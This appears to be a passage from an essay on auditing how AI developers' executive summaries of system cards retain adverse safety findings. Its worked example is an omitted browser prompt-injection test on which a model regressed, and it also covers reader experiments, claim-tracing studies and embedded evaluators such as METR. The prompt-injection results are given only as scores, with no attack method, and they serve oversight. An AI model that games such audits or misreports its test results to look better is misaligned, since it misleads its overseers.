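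A gap can also be fair if the adverse findings are mostly trivial, and weighting the findings helps to check this. Suppose the coders give two of Heron 2's adverse findings, including the tripled dosing errors, a weight of 10 and the other 18 a weight of 1, for a total of 38. If the summary's five adverse findings include both serious ones, weighted retention is 23/38, or 61%. If they include neither, it is 5/38, or 13%, though unweighted retention is 25% in both cases. Weights are a matter of judgement and depend on the reader, so the coders should name the intended reader, fix the weights before anyone opens the summary, and publish the unweighted result too.

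### The four prompt-injection tests

In the Fable 5 executive summary, Anthropic includes three of its four prompt injection tests and omits the browser test, the only one where Mythos 5 did worse than both predecessors. The summary therefore retains 0% of the adverse results (zero of one) and 100% of the others (three of three), a gap of 100 percentage points.

Leaving out the browser test is very weak evidence of selective emphasis, because a writer who dropped one of the four tests at random would drop that one a quarter of the time.

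The result also depends on which model the auditor uses for comparison and what counts as giving a result's size. A partner moving from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 would score the coding and computer-use results as adverse too, because attacks succeeded slightly more often than against Preview. Adverse retention would then be two out of three, and the gap would shrink to 33 points. The summary gives no figures for any of the four tests, only rankings such as "in between". If the auditor required figures, three tests would count as softened and one as absent, so both retention rates would be zero and the gap would disappear.

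The same chapter compares Mythos 5 with its two predecessors on five more tests. Mythos 5 was worse than both at refusing harmful coding requests and better than both at helping with legitimate security work. It scored between them on refusing harmful tasks on a computer (86%, against 94% for Mythos Preview and 82% for Opus 4.8) and on two simulated influence campaigns, which Anthropic ran on versions of the models with less safety training.

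If the summary includes none of these five results, it retains none of the chapter's two adverse results and three of its seven others, a gap of 43 percentage points. A writer choosing three of the nine results at random would miss both adverse ones 42% of the time. The extra results therefore weaken the evidence of slant, even though the summary omits a second adverse result.

Anthropic's phrase "coding and computer-use safety tests" is ambiguous. If it also covers harmful requests, the summary misstates the result for harmful coding requests, and the scoring sheet needs a fourth label for misstated findings.

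Coding the whole card would give the auditor enough findings to tell a pattern from chance. It would also include the chapters on self-harm and biological weapons, where Anthropic did put bad news in the executive summary, so the overall gap may be much smaller than in this chapter. A critic's list of omissions, such as Simula's, can't establish whether there is a pattern because the critic chose the examples.

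An auditor could also follow one test through several releases. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against the later Claude Opus 5 in any of 129 browser scenarios. If a company regularly puts a test in its summaries after a good result and leaves it out after a bad one, that would be much better evidence of selective emphasis than a single omission.

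### Testing readers

Coding shows what people could learn from a summary. The auditor can test what they actually learn by running the experiment suggested earlier for Heron 2, in which people are randomly given either the summary or the matching chapter and then asked questions from the coders' list.

The questions should cover favourable findings as well as adverse ones, because people who read two pages will know less about most things than people who read a whole chapter, even if the summary isn't slanted. Suppose that readers of the chapter correctly answer 70% of the questions about adverse findings and 72% of those about favourable ones, while readers of the summary answer 40% and 66%. The summary's readers scored 30 points lower on adverse findings but only 6 points lower on favourable ones. The 24-point difference measures how much more they missed about the adverse findings.

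Each question also needs a "can't tell from this text" option, to distinguish readers who were misled from those who were only uninformed. One reader of the Fable 5 summary might wrongly believe that web-page attacks worked less often against Mythos 5 than against Opus 4.8, while another might realise that the summary doesn't cover the subject. The coders would record the same omission for both. The distinction could matter a lot, because people seem to be bad at noticing when a text doesn't answer a question, as in the experiment where they rarely chose "cannot infer".

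Both groups should have the same short reading time, perhaps ten minutes. Otherwise, the experiment would compare the summary with a careful reading of the full chapter, which few customers would do.

### Tracing claims and scoring disclosure

In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues did something close to the first half of this audit. Two annotators, one who knew AI safety practices and one who knew machine learning, listed the claims in OpenAI's card for GPT-5, which is about 60 pages long. They then worked out which requirement each claim seemed meant to satisfy, such as "GPT-5 shall be fair". In meetings with a third expert, they settled on 74 claims and 22 requirements.

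The 74 claims were spread very unevenly across the requirements. Of these, 29 supported the requirement about biological and chemical capabilities, while only one supported the requirement about fairness. A requirement about users' emotional dependence was supported by a plan for future research rather than a result.

This method is good at finding reassuring statements with little support. It is less suited to finding selective emphasis, because Khuu and colleagues define a claim as a statement about what a system can or can't do, or about a threat that the developer has mitigated. That definition doesn't obviously cover a threat that got worse. The requirements also come from the claims, so the list of requirements would omit any subject that OpenAI never mentioned in the card.

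An auditor could apply the method to a summary instead, looking in the body for the evidence behind each reassuring sentence. An auditor who did this with Anthropic's sentence about its "most robust generally-available model" would soon have found the browser test.

In the study, the meetings to agree on the claims took about ten hours over three weeks. At the same rate per page, the Fable 5 card would take about 50 hours of meetings, plus the time spent reading.

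*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) proposes a way to score how well a public document supports a particular safety claim. The auditor gives ratings from 0 to 4 in eight categories, whose weights add up to 100. The category for safeguards and remaining risk has the largest weight, 18, so raising its rating from 2 to 4 adds 9 points. A developer that redacts information can get partial credit for explaining what it withheld and why, but it gets little or no credit for information it doesn't report at all.

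The auditor reports confidence in the evidence separately from the score, because a well-organised document can rest on evidence that no outsider can inspect. A retention audit needs the same separation. Even if Anthropic's summary had repeated every detail of its February staff survey, the survey would still have been weak evidence. But Samadi's score applies to one claim at a time, so it can't show whether a developer put its best claims in the most prominent places.

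Transparency indexes score companies on whether they disclose facts at all. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from the December 2025 edition of one such index, records how Anthropic gets its training data and quotes the company's description of its web crawler. A similar description is on page 12 of the Fable 5 card. Anthropic would presumably get the same credit if it were on page 300, which is reasonable for a fact about a web crawler. But the browser regression would also count as fully disclosed under this kind of scoring. An index is more useful for finding subjects that a company never covers, which a retention audit will miss.

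### Language models as coders

A language model could draft a list of findings from a 300-page card in minutes, which would make it practical to audit every major release. However, the model might introduce its own slant.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compares 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models made the findings sound more general than they were, even when asked to be accurate. For example, a model might turn "the drug helped patients in this trial" into "the drug helps patients". The odds of such a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by people.

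Newer models have replaced all ten, so those rates are a poor guide to current models. But the type of error is still worth checking for, because a model that leaves out a finding's limits when it summarizes could easily rate a summary with the same omission as faithful.

Factual mistakes are another risk. Samadi worked partly from a "Deep Research dossier", apparently the output of an AI research tool. Samadi checked the originals and found that the dossier had the wrong date for OpenAI's safety framework and relied on an old version of Google DeepMind's.

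An auditor can treat the model as one more coder. People code a few chapters, compare their labels with the model's, and let it code the rest only if the agreement is good. The model should give a page number for each finding so that someone can check it. The model should probably come from a different company than the card, or the auditor could use several companies' models and look at where they disagree.

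### What outsiders can't see

An outside auditor can only compare public texts. If a developer leaves a bad result out of the full document, its adverse retention will even improve, because the summary has one fewer adverse finding to omit.

A company can also sound more confident in the public version of a report than in the private one. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly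 two" would have been more informative.

The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, so it wasn't false, but it left out the doubt. Readers could not have discovered this by comparing the public report with its summary. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

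METR could make this comparison because it now has people inside Anthropic. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions.

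In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

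The assessment is itself a summary of a fuller document that outsiders can't see. They can't calculate how much of that document it retains, but METR's table gives them some idea of what is missing.

METR had reviewed a different part of the August report under older terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Deeper access gives a company more secrets to protect, so counting redactions would make the older arrangement look better, even though its evaluators had weaker rights and saw much less.

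OpenAI announced similar arrangements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

It is uncertain how independent such evaluators can be. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argued a month before the October announcement that METR had too few staff, was too close to Anthropic, and would have only authority that the company could take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants with comparable ties, such as having lived with or dated the people they audit, would normally have to step aside.

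The bar on vetoes addresses part of this objection, and METR's criticism of the "factor of 2" wording suggests METR is willing to contradict Anthropic in public. But Anthropic granted the access voluntarily, so the concern about authority remains. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), about a second group of evaluators, acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

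Developers could borrow a practice from METR for their own summaries. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states near the top that the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. An executive summary could similarly state that it includes every material regression in the full card. If a developer left one out, that statement would be false, which is easier to challenge than an omission.

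### Gaming the measure

If journalists or regulators began ranking companies by the gap, companies would look for easy ways to shrink it. An empty summary has a gap of zero because it includes neither good news nor bad, so the auditor should publish both retention rates alongside the gap. A company could also fill its summary with trivial bad news while leaving out the dosing errors, which is a good reason to use severity weights.

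Cutting bad results from the full document would be much more damaging than leaving them out of the summary. If Anthropic had left the browser test out of the Fable 5 card, the card's summary would have had a perfect retention score on prompt injection. Ranking companies by retention could therefore reward those that test or publish less. To counter this, the auditor can report how many adverse findings the card contains and check whether any tests from the previous card are missing. An embedded evaluator could also compare the card with the tests the company ran.

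Companies could also learn to write summaries that satisfy the coders without informing readers. "Our safeguards stopped 93.5% of attacks" reports the browser result exactly, but few readers would guess that the predecessors' safeguards had stopped 98% and 99.5%. A strict coder would mark the finding as softened because the comparison is missing, though a tired one might not. A reader test is harder to game, because to pass it the company would have to write something that people understand correctly. Such tests cost too much to run on every chapter of every card, but an auditor could choose one chapter at random after publication, when the company can no longer rewrite the summary.
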